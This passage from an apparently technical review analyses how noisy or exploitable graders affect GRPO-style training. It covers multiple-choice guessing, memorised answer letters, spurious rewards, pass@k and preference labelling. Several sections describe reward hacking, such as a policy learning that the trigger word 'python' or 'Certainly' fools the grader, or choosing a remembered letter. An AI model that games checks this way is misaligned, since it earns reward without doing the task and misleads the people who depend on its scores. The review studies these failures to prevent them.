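The factor 1 − *f* is a case of Youden's index, *J*, which here is the share of sound answers that earn the reward minus the share of flawed answers that do. A perfect marker has a *J* of 1 and a coin toss has a *J* of 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, consider a marker that wrongly accepts a fixed share ρ₀ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fixed share ρ₁ of good ones. If *R*\* is the reward an answer deserves and *R* the reward it gets, then

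$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid R^*] = J\,R^* + \rho_0, \qquad J = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant ρ₀ and leaves the true signal multiplied by *J*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of marking errors, points out that a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a wrong acceptance if the reward is meant to teach valid reasoning. The theory therefore applies to lucky guesses. In the eight-answer example, *J* is 0.75 with blind guessing and 0.1 with weak distractors.

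In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO as a kind of natural selection, in which good and bad ways of answering compete for probability. In their model, over a whole training run, bad answers die out if *J* is above 0 and take over if it is below 0, while at 0 nothing changes on average. Errors that leave *J* positive change how long training takes but not where it ends. As a rule of thumb, a *J* of 0.5 doubles the computation needed.

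Their formula for the late stage of training predicts a smaller penalty from multiple-choice questions. If the marker accepts every sound answer, the number of steps needed to reach a given low error rate grows with 1/√*J*. Blind guessing among four options would then add about 15% to the number of steps, and weak distractors would roughly triple it. The formula describes an idealised run with very large groups. With groups of eight, unanimous groups would waste more of the computation.

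The theory makes three demanding assumptions: each kind of answer has a fixed error rate, the policy already answers soundly some of the time, and training continues long enough for the slower run to catch up. Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random while training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks, and accuracy did start to fall where *J* crossed zero, but the runs ended before the noisy ones had caught up. Gupta and Joshi report that at a *J* of 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0% when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8% without errors. Wrong acceptances, the kind of error that guessing produces, therefore reduce accuracy more than *J* alone would predict.

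Other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review show that some models tolerate wrong rewards better than others. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although *J* was still 0.4. Random errors can also harm performance outside the training task. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, uncorrected errors cut a small Llama model's score on the school-science test ARC from 73.9% to 43.9%.

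### Correcting for luck

A developer who knows the error rates can undo their average effect with a correction from Cai and colleagues, which replaces each reward *R* with (*R* − ρ₀)/*J*. For blind guessing among four options, a right choice then earns 1 and a wrong one −1/3, which is the penalty used in formula scoring. But the original GRPO cancels this correction. It subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same advantages for any two reward values as long as the right answer earns more. Formula scoring therefore has no effect in the original GRPO unless the policy can abstain. Cai and colleagues apply their correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards.

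Gupta and Joshi prefer a second correction, which needs only the rate of wrong rejections, ρ₁. It weights accepted answers by ρ₁ and rejected ones by ρ₁ − 1. If sound reasoning never misses the keyed option, these weights are 0 and −1, so the policy learns only from its wrong choices. That makes sense for multiple-choice questions, where a right choice is little evidence of sound reasoning but a wrong one proves that some step failed. They report that this correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2 in mathematics tests where the marker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats.

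Neither correction would stop a reliable shortcut. A shortcut that always finds the option marked correct never produces a wrong choice, so a policy that learns only from wrong choices would not learn to drop it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes errors are unrelated to the content of the response, and that phrases which fool a grader violate this assumption.

### Errors that the policy can seek out

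Suppose four of the six flawed answers are blind guesses, which are right 25% of the time, and the other two follow a clue in the options that is right 90% of the time. The group's average reward is now 0.6. The average advantage is +0.4 for the sound answers, +0.3 for the answers that follow the clue, and −0.35 for the blind guesses. The flawed answers together still have a negative average advantage, but training reinforces following the clue almost as strongly as sound reasoning.

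When a policy can't solve a question, none of its answers come from sound reasoning, so the reward favours whichever way of guessing is right more often. Suppose four of its eight answers are blind guesses among four options and the other four are guesses made after eliminating two wrong options. The guesses made after elimination have an average advantage of +0.125, and the blind guesses have −0.125. Eight equally blind guesses would have produced only random drift. Fixed options therefore steadily train a policy to eliminate options on the questions where it has the most to learn about the subject.

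Rad and colleagues also proved that when several kinds of correct solution always earn the reward, the one most common at the start eventually replaces the others. A shortcut that always finds the keyed option earns the same reward as a correct solution, so by the same logic it would replace sound reasoning wherever the policy used the shortcut more often at the start.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* examines how wrongly accepted answers can spread. It shows that correctness falls while reward rises whenever the growing share of wrong answers among those accepted outweighs the increase in acceptance. For example, if the marker accepts 50% of responses and a fifth of those are wrong, 40% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 60% but two-fifths of the accepted responses are wrong, only 36% of all responses are correct.

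Two effects determine whether guessed and memorised answers become a larger share of the rewarded answers. First, they contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so they reinforce themselves more as they become more common. Second, learning to produce sound answers changes the policy in other ways, which can either increase that share or stop its growth. For example, if learning to compare the options helps the policy reason a little better and guess much better, training on sound answers also promotes guesses.

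This analysis covers errors that a policy learns to produce more often, which the theory of random errors does not. It assumes that the marker never changes or rejects a good answer, and that training follows the average reward smoothly, without GRPO's comparison within groups. It also describes only the direction of change at a given moment. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under GRPO the largest gap in the field.

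The experimental evidence is clear but narrow. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with a grader that wrongly accepted any response containing the trigger word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with an accurate grader. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of a response, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because honest answers earned more reward. The damage depended on the reward from a trigger multiplied by how often the model used it at the start of training. By this reasoning, guessing between two remaining options earns more reward than working out the answer only on questions the model usually gets wrong.

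Some errors inflate the reward without giving the policy anything to learn. In another experiment in the review, flawed tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed. The wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. A high rate of false rewards is therefore not enough to predict harm.

### When the key is wrong

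A wrong answer key can make *J* negative. In the eight-answer example, suppose the key lists a distractor as correct. The two sound answers earn nothing, while the flawed answers, which are blind guesses, match the key a quarter of the time. The sound answers then have an average advantage of −0.19 and the flawed ones +0.06. If the distractor attracts half of the flawed answers, the advantages are −0.375 and +0.125, and training discourages sound reasoning quite strongly.

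A wrong answer key does less harm on an open-ended question than on a multiple-choice one, because fewer responses match it. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that uses a model's own most frequent answer as the key. At the start, only 37% of these keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key. With only four options, they often match. This is a stronger reason to remove the options than lucky guessing is, at least for question sets with unchecked keys.

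Even open-ended training suffers if the wrong answer keys match answers that the model tends to give. In work by Zhu and Kang that the review covers, such keys lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of all keys and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. Only rechecking the keys helped; a correction for random errors did not.

### From a lucky guess to a remembered letter

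Whether a blind guess is a random error depends on how often the policy has been trained on the question. On the first attempt, a guess can match the keyed letter, E, only by chance. But when a response ending in E is rewarded, GRPO makes E more likely after that question, whatever reasoning came before it. When the question returns, flawed reasoning will end at E more often. As *f* rises from 25% towards 90%, the average advantage of sound reasoning falls from +0.56 to +0.075, even though the question is the same. A run that goes through its questions ten times, as Med-RLVR did, gives this many opportunities to happen.

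Trained models show possible signs of having memorised answer letters. In the replacement test by Liu, Li and colleagues, the options after the missing one moved up a letter. Models often chose the letter that had been correct, although it now marked a wrong option. Eight models did this at rates of 30.6% to 42.5% on MMMU, and three models did it at rates of 28.5% to 36.2% on MMLU-Pro.

Liu, Li and colleagues call this positional memorisation, but don't state what the percentages are shares of. If they are shares of the wrong choices, chance alone would produce 25% to 33% with four options, so the MMMU figures are only weak evidence. With ten options, chance would produce about 10%, which would not explain the MMLU-Pro figures. Memorisation could explain them, but many lists also put numbers in order, which could have the same effect. If the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the right answer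 is 4, removing 4 moves 5 into its place, and a model that picks the nearest remaining number may choose the letter that used to be correct without remembering anything.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Models may also have memorised answers during earlier training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave strong evidence of this in *Spurious Rewards*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The questions were open-ended, but the result matters for any training that might reward guesses. The table shows the improvement on MATH-500.

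| What earned the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training question | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Following the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards have a *J* of 0 and should have had no average effect. Rewarding incorrect answers should have lowered accuracy. Since both raised accuracy by more than 20 points, most of the improvement can't have come from information in the reward. Training with the correct answer key raised accuracy only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

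Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise to only 2.4%, while a word at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore holds back rare habits more than common ones, so a model can drift towards its common habits even when the rewards are random. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2.

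Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math's training data had included the MATH-500 test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Wu and colleagues then repeated the training with RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. On these, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement beyond what the original model could do.

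The reconstruction test is strong evidence that the model had seen the problems, but it doesn't prove that random rewards worked by helping it recall the answers. RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in the kind of problem as well as in novelty, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for long sums. AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, has problems closer in kind to those in MATH-500, and gains from random rewards largely vanished there too, which supports Wu and colleagues.

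Later papers disagree about the explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports Wu and colleagues' account and proposes that such rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this because its training questions came from collections not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. But the model could still have memorised answers to the test questions, and the list of sources may be incomplete. The same paper also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family and calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to serve as a learning signal. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's output less varied.

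*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random word fragments instead of questions and rewarded its responses at random. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The models can't have learned any answers from these prompts, so the training must have made them use something they already had. That could be an ability to reason, a better answer format or, in principle, stored answers to the test problems.

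Shao and colleagues found that a model's score may improve even without training. Their paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a meaningless prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. The untrained model's score evidently understated what it could already do, so almost any training could raise it substantially. Memorised answers probably account for part of that gain on MATH-500, but they are unlikely to explain the gains in every model that improved.

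In fixed-option training, beating the untrained model proves little. Comparing models trained on two question sets, as Guo and colleagues did with original and curated distractors, is safer because both models would benefit from any dormant ability. The debate also weakens the evidence that training tolerates random errors. The model that coped with reversed rewards on 40% of its questions was a Qwen model tested on MATH-500, and 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used at least one Qwen model.

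### Checking for memorised answers

No single check separates memory from ability, because each one changes something else as well.

| Check | Detects a remembered letter | Detects remembered wording | What else could lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | Yes | No | A preference for certain letters |
| Change a number so that the answer changes | Yes, if the keyed letter also changes | Yes | Harder arithmetic |
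| Replace the right answer with "none of the others" | Yes, if "none" gets a different letter | Yes | Inability to reject a whole list |
| Write fresh questions | Yes | Yes | Different topics or difficulty |

Changing a number in a question is especially informative if the old answer stays in the list. Suppose a question asks what dose to give a 20-kilogram child at 5 milligrams per kilogram, and the answer is 100 milligrams. The developer changes the weight to 30 kilograms, makes 150 milligrams the correct option and keeps 100 as a distractor. A policy that has memorised the original question will tend to choose 100, while one that can't do the calculation will spread its mistakes over the wrong options. If the answer doesn't depend on a number, the developer can change another fact that determines it.

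*None of the Others* (2025) proposes the replacement test to tell reasoning from memorisation, since a model could not have memorised a link between the question and the new correct option. But forced guessing could also cause a large drop in accuracy, so this test works best as a supplement to the other checks.

Fresh questions must be newer than the model's training data or come from a generator, as in RandomCalculation. To account for differences in difficulty, the developer can test a model that has seen neither the old questions nor the new ones. If that model scores 60% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones, while the trained policy falls from 80% to 60%, difficulty explains only about five points of the policy's 20-point drop.

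The developer can check for memorisation during reward training by setting aside a random part of the question set beforehand. Both parts should be equally difficult, so a growing gap between the policy's scores on them points to memorisation. Answers memorised in earlier training would raise both scores, so Gupta and Joshi also recommend baselines with random and format-only rewards, more than one family of models, and tests published after the models were trained.

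### Which false rewards do the damage

Blind guesses are nearly harmless on questions that the policy sees only once or twice. They waste some computation and, in a short run, reduce accuracy somewhat, but sound reasoning still has a clear advantage. Weak distractors slow learning severely, because most answers earn the reward regardless of how the policy reasons. A developer could in principle compensate with more training, but extra passes through the same questions would give the policy more chances to memorise them.

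Reliable clues and remembered answers redirect the training by letting the policy earn rewards without sound reasoning, and wrong answer keys do so by penalising sound reasoning directly. A developer with limited time should therefore check the keys first, then look for clues with an options-only test and limit how often each question is repeated. Blind luck, the reason Moonshot AI and ByteDance gave for excluding or converting multiple-choice questions, is the least serious of these problems.

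## Whether training on options narrows what a model can do

Training could make a model less capable in some respects even if it never rewarded flawed reasoning. Researchers who say that training on options narrows a model may mean that it improves only when it can see the options, that it loses some of the variety in its solutions, or that it becomes tied to one format, such as ten-option questions or one-letter replies. These problems need separate tests. For example, a model that answered every open-ended question with a letter would score zero even if it had lost no knowledge.

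### Better with options, worse without them

Liu, Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in their original form. They then compared the trained and untrained models on two tests, with and without options.

| Model and test | With options, before | With options, after | Without options, before | Without options, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MMMU | 51.6% | 56.4% | 21.4% | 17.1% |
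| 3B, MMMU | 46.6% | 50.9% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 53.4% | 53.6% | 27.6% | 27.0% |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 39.5% | 47.4% | 21.1% | 20.4% |

Only the 7B model on MMMU became clearly worse when tested without options, losing 4.3 points while gaining 4.8 with them. In the other three comparisons, open-ended accuracy fell by less than one point. The gap between the formats still widened considerably for the 3B model, almost entirely because its multiple-choice scores rose, but those gains did not carry over to open-ended questions.

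The same researchers found larger losses on the tests they had rewritten with ReVeL, their method for converting multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Training on the original questions lowered open-ended accuracy in all eight combinations of model and test. The 7B model's average fell from 28.5% to 24.7%, and its scores on MMMU and MMLU-Pro each fell by 6.6 points. The MMLU-Pro loss in the table is only 0.6 points, so the estimate depends heavily on how the open-ended questions are worded and marked. The eight results also come from only two trained models, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate experiments.

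A further run suggests that much of the loss came from a learned way of answering. When Liu, Li and colleagues added open-ended questions from the same collection to the multiple-choice ones, the 7B model's open-ended average rose to 29.5%, one point above its average before training, while its multiple-choice average stayed at 47.8%. The 3B model's open-ended average rose to 21.8%, compared with 19.7% after multiple-choice training alone and 21.3% before training. The mixed set contained more questions, so additional training may explain part of the recovery. But the new questions are unlikely to have restored forgotten facts about other subjects. More probably, multiple-choice training had made the models worse at producing answers without options, and some training on open-ended questions corrected this.

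The training setup may also have made the losses larger. The runs went through the questions up to ten times, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty might have preserved more of the model's open-ended ability, but it might also have reduced the gain on multiple-choice questions.

### Learning to write by choosing between responses

In a method from Baidu, training on options seems to improve open-ended writing rather than narrow what the model can do. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* describes the method, VMR-RLVR, which turns preference pairs into two-option questions, with the responses in random order, and rewards the policy for picking the better one.

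The researchers built about 20,000 of these two-option questions and removed those the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. In early experiments, they trained only on the choices, and the responses became very short. Their published graph shows response length during training, when the policy only had to return a letter, so it doesn't show how short the model's answers to ordinary requests became. But the researchers considered the effect serious enough to change the method.

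They added a small amount of ordinary reward-model training, in which the policy writes its own responses. If *J*_choice is the average reward for choosing and *J*_writing the average score for writing, training maximises

$$J = J_{\text{choice}} + 0.1\,J_{\text{writing}}$$

The writing part used about 1,000 prompts, or 5% of a set of 20,000. For comparison, the researchers had the same models write responses to all 20,000 prompts and trained them using the same reward model's scores. The table shows average scores on seven tests of chat, creative writing and instruction following.

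| Starting model | Before training | Reward-model training | VMR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The first two are reasoning models and gained 2 to 3.5 points over reward-model training. The third, an ordinary model, gained 0.5 points and did better on only four of the seven tests. The researchers conclude that a model needs strong reasoning skills to benefit much from the method.

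The average gain across the seven tests is hard to interpret because the tests use different scales. For the larger reasoning model, nearly half of the 3.29-point gain comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test where its score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. Another quarter comes from one creative-writing test. Scores on the two instruction-following tests rose by about 1.3 points each. Language models judge most of the seven tests and may favour long responses, but the trained model's responses were about as long as those from reward-model training.

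The researchers also trained the 14B reasoning model on the same pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model. The average reached only 33.77, so the preference data alone don't explain the result. Judging the pairs, at least when combined with the writing part, helped more than learning to imitate the better responses.

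The result depends heavily on the writing prompts. When the researchers kept the two-option questions but took the 1,000 writing prompts from the preference data instead of the more varied set, the average fell from 40.76 to 35.60, a larger difference than the advantage over reward-model training. They published no test scores for a policy trained only on the choices or only on the 1,000 prompts, so the experiment can't show how much the choices contributed or whether choosing between options is enough by itself to improve writing.

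### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in so many ways that they hardly contradict each other.

| | Liu, Li and colleagues | VMR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 5,000 exam-style questions, many with images | About 20,000 requests with two responses each |
| Content of an option | A short answer | A complete response |
| Models | Ordinary models with 3 and 7 billion parameters | Mainly reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion |
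| Practice without options | None, except in the mixed run | About 1,000 writing prompts |
| Open-ended tests | Questions with a reference answer | Mostly writing and conversation |
| Main comparison | The untrained model | Training with a reward model |

The content of the options probably matters most. The option "nitrofurantoin" gives the policy the answer it was supposed to produce, but no example of how to reach it. Two complete letters of condolence show the policy what good and bad letters look like, and explaining which is better takes some of the same judgement as writing one. The tests add to this difference, because an exam question without options requires the model to recall a particular fact unaided, which a conversation test rarely does.

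In both studies, training on choices alone seems to have made the model worse at answering in its own words, and adding open-ended practice largely prevented or reversed the harm. A developer who wants to use multiple-choice questions can therefore mix in open-ended ones with little downside. Neither study varied the proportion of open-ended questions, so the 5% in VMR-RLVR is only one amount that worked.

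Training on options can also improve a model's performance on kinds of input that the training questions lacked. In *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), RLVR on text-only medical multiple-choice questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six medical tests with images from 53.5% to 54.9%. Training the same model to imitate written reasoning on the text questions lowered its average to 43.8%. The 1.4-point gain from RLVR doesn't show that the model can do without options, because the tests were not designed to compare answers given with and without them.

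### Each remedy does best in its own format

Supporters of converting questions and supporters of curating distractors both report gains, but they mostly measured them on different kinds of test. The table compares each remedy with its closest rival. For Guo and colleagues, that rival is the conversion method with the highest average, which deletes the options and drops unsuitable questions.

| Comparison | Difference on multiple-choice tests | Difference on other tests |
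|---|---|---|
| ReVeL over original options, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +0.2 | +8.3 |
| ReVeL over original options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.0 | +9.3 |
| Curated distractors over conversion, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.5 | −0.9 |
| Curated distractors over conversion, Qwen2-7B | +1.9 | +1.1 |

ReVeL's advantage is almost entirely on open-ended questions, which ReVeL had also rewritten. Guo and colleagues' advantage is mainly on multiple-choice tests. Their only other test is PubMedQA, where the answer is always yes, no or maybe, so the last two figures in the right-hand column are weak evidence of how well a model answers questions without fixed options.

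Guo and colleagues attribute Llama's result on PubMedQA to format. Training on the converted questions had given the competing methods' models practice with short answers, and Llama's performance also dropped more consistently when the number of options changed between training and testing. They note that Qwen2, which was less sensitive to format, did best on PubMedQA after training on curated distractors. This explanation is reasonable, but it applies equally to the four multiple-choice tests, where training with options gave their own method the format advantage.

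Practice with a format doesn't fully explain how well a model does on tests. The model that Akter and colleagues trained without options did slightly better than the one they trained with options, even though the tests were mostly multiple-choice.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A fair comparison would use one set of question stems that make sense without options. A developer would train copies of the same policy on these stems with the original options, with curated distractors, without options, or with a mixture of the formats. Every copy would get the same number of questions and the same amount of computation. Each would also briefly practice answering both with a letter and in its own words, so that an unfamiliar format would not decide the result.

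The developer would then test every policy on new question stems, each with and without options. Neither the model that converted the training questions nor the one that wrote the distractors should have prepared the test. Some questions should come from a collection that never had options, such as SimpleQA. The test would need several thousand questions, because with only 1,000, a two-point difference between policies that score around 30% could easily be chance. Repeating the training with different random seeds and a second family of models would show how much the result depends on the seed or the model family.

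If the policy trained on curated distractors matched the converted one in free text, that would support the claim that learning to reject tempting mistakes helps beyond multiple-choice questions. If it improved only when given options, even after practice with both formats, the skill would depend on the options. If the brief practice removed most of the differences, format would have been their main cause, and a developer could choose the training method based on cost. If a mixture did well on both kinds of test, developers would not need to choose between the two remedies.

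### Whether reward training loses solutions

The loss of varied solutions is a concern for RLVR in general, even when questions have no options. (Models trained on preferences can lose variety as well.) Researchers usually study it with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is marked correct. If a model gives *n* answers to a question and *c* of them are correct, the usual estimate is

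$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* answers drawn at random from the *n* are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 77%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with the base models they started from, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, as training continued, the share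 of training questions solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, at the expense of losing some others. In support of this, they found that the base model assigned quite high probability to a trained model's responses to two competition problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised pass@*k* at every value of *k* they measured. This suggests that the limit came from the reward training, not the model's size.

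### Why repeated attempts mislead when there are options

Pass@*k* gives credit if any of *k* answers is correct, so it rewards varied guessing. The table shows the chance that blind guesses include the correct answer.

| Attempts | Two options | Four options | Ten options | Whole number from 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 90% | 57% | 0.8% |
| 32 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 97% | 3% |
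| 1,024 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 64% |

Suppose a base model guesses blindly on every four-option question, and training turns it into a policy that reliably solves 85% of them and repeats the same wrong answer on each of the rest. Pass@1 rises from 25% to 85%, but pass@8 falls from 90% to 85%. Someone who looked only at pass@8 would conclude that training had narrowed the model's abilities, even though it had replaced guesses with knowledge. Subtracting the guessing rate doesn't help much, because with four options and eight attempts only 10 points separate a blind guesser from a perfect model.

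*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of *k* between 2 and 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. That range is reasonable for open-ended mathematics but far too high for a four-option question.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, Cover@τ, that counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the attempts are correct. With many attempts and τ set at 50%, a model guessing blindly among four options scores close to zero. A model that can eliminate two of the options guesses correctly about half the time, so screening out its guesses requires a higher τ. However, Cover@τ also excludes genuine solutions that a model finds only occasionally, which are the ones Yue and colleagues believe RLVR loses.

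Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the findings of Yue and colleagues. They removed the multiple-choice questions from their visual tests, and they found the same pattern in programming, where a guessed program would have to pass every test. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a harder competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models could evidently solve some difficult problems by sound reasoning, but the samples are small, especially for AIME.

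### Counting only sound solutions

The main reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@*K*, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter language model to grade the reasoning in each response several times, and checked some of the grades by hand.

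Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it with RLVR. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@*K*, but the trained model kept a clear lead for up to 1,024 attempts on a stricter measure that also requires sound reasoning. The difference was small on two easier tests because the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that this was because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva has many physics problems and less restricted answer formats. If so, training on one answer format can limit a model's gains even when that format isn't multiple choice.

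Using a judge to check the reasoning doesn't fully prevent lucky guesses from earning credit over many attempts. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts reach the right answer by luck and the judge wrongly accepts the reasoning in 5% of those. Only 0.25% of attempts then get undeserved credit, but over 1,024 attempts the chance that at least one does is about 92%. This error would mostly favour the base model, which guesses more, so it can't easily explain the trained model's lead. A judge biased towards the trained model's writing style could explain it. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

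Wen and colleagues also found that correct answers could hide slow progress in reasoning. After 180 training steps, the model they trained answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. The questions were open-ended, so the model can't have reached those answers by guessing from a short list.

### Solutions gained and lost

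An overall pass@*k* score can hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that after RLVR, the model could solve some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts. As training continued, a larger number became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost the ability to solve 6.3% of the problems and gained the ability to solve another 5.4%. Both results are evidence against the claim that RLVR never produces new solutions.

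Some of these gains and losses are due to chance or unfinished attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared trained and base models on physics problems, giving each model eight attempts per problem. Only the trained model solved the problem in 392 of 5,400 comparisons, and only the base model did in 457. In two-thirds of these cases, the losing model had at least one unfinished attempt, so a longer response limit might have reversed many of the results.

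A model may still be able to carry out a solution that it has stopped producing. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that the range of solutions fell by up to 67% during training. When the researchers supplied only the opening of a type of solution that the model rarely produced, the share it completed rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Training had mainly made the model less likely to start those solutions. Combining the trained model's later layers with those from an earlier stage of training restored some of the range without lowering pass@1.

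The line between improving old skills and acquiring new ones is also blurry. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a long solution may be out of reach because each step is unreliable. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time, it solves the problem about 0.6% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. The model can then solve a problem it would almost always have failed before, after improving only at steps it could already perform.

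These experiments show that RLVR can reduce variety, but they don't compare training with and without options, so they can't show whether options make the loss worse. A developer could test this by training one policy with options and one without, then recording which open-ended problems each gains and loses relative to the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the lost problems alongside the overall score. The developer should also have the policies' reasoning sorted by method, because a policy that once solved a problem in three ways and now uses only one would still count as having solved it.

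## Preference comparisons in which neither answer is good

A labeller can only compare the two responses that the policy wrote. If both are false, the labeller still has to prefer one, and training then makes the policy more likely to write answers like the preferred one.

### What the scores leave out

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. One response confidently says Sydney, and the other says it might be Melbourne. Labellers who don't know the answer choose Sydney 73% of the time because that response sounds more certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this puts Sydney one point above Melbourne. Scores of 1 and 0 fit these choices perfectly, but so do −4 and −5, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Comparisons between the two answers therefore can't show whether one is decent or both are terrible, however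 many are collected. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, since labellers compare only answers to the same prompt. A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so its scores may still track quality across prompts to some extent, but nothing in the comparisons requires this.

The constant also has no effect when the scores are used to train the policy. If π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, the best policy under that penalty gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a probability of

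$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, and *Z*(*x*) cancels it. GRPO removes the constant too, when it subtracts the group's average reward.

The table shows the example through training with β set to 1. In the first case, labellers never saw the answer "Canberra", and the reward model learned only to favour a confident tone. In the second, labellers also compared "Canberra" with the other answers.

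| Answer | Before training | Score, Canberra never compared | After training | Score, Canberra compared | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, confident | 45% | 1 | 69% | 1 | 33% |
| Melbourne, tentative | 45% | 0 | 25% | 0 | 12% |
| Canberra, tentative | 10% | 0 | 6% | 3 | 55% |

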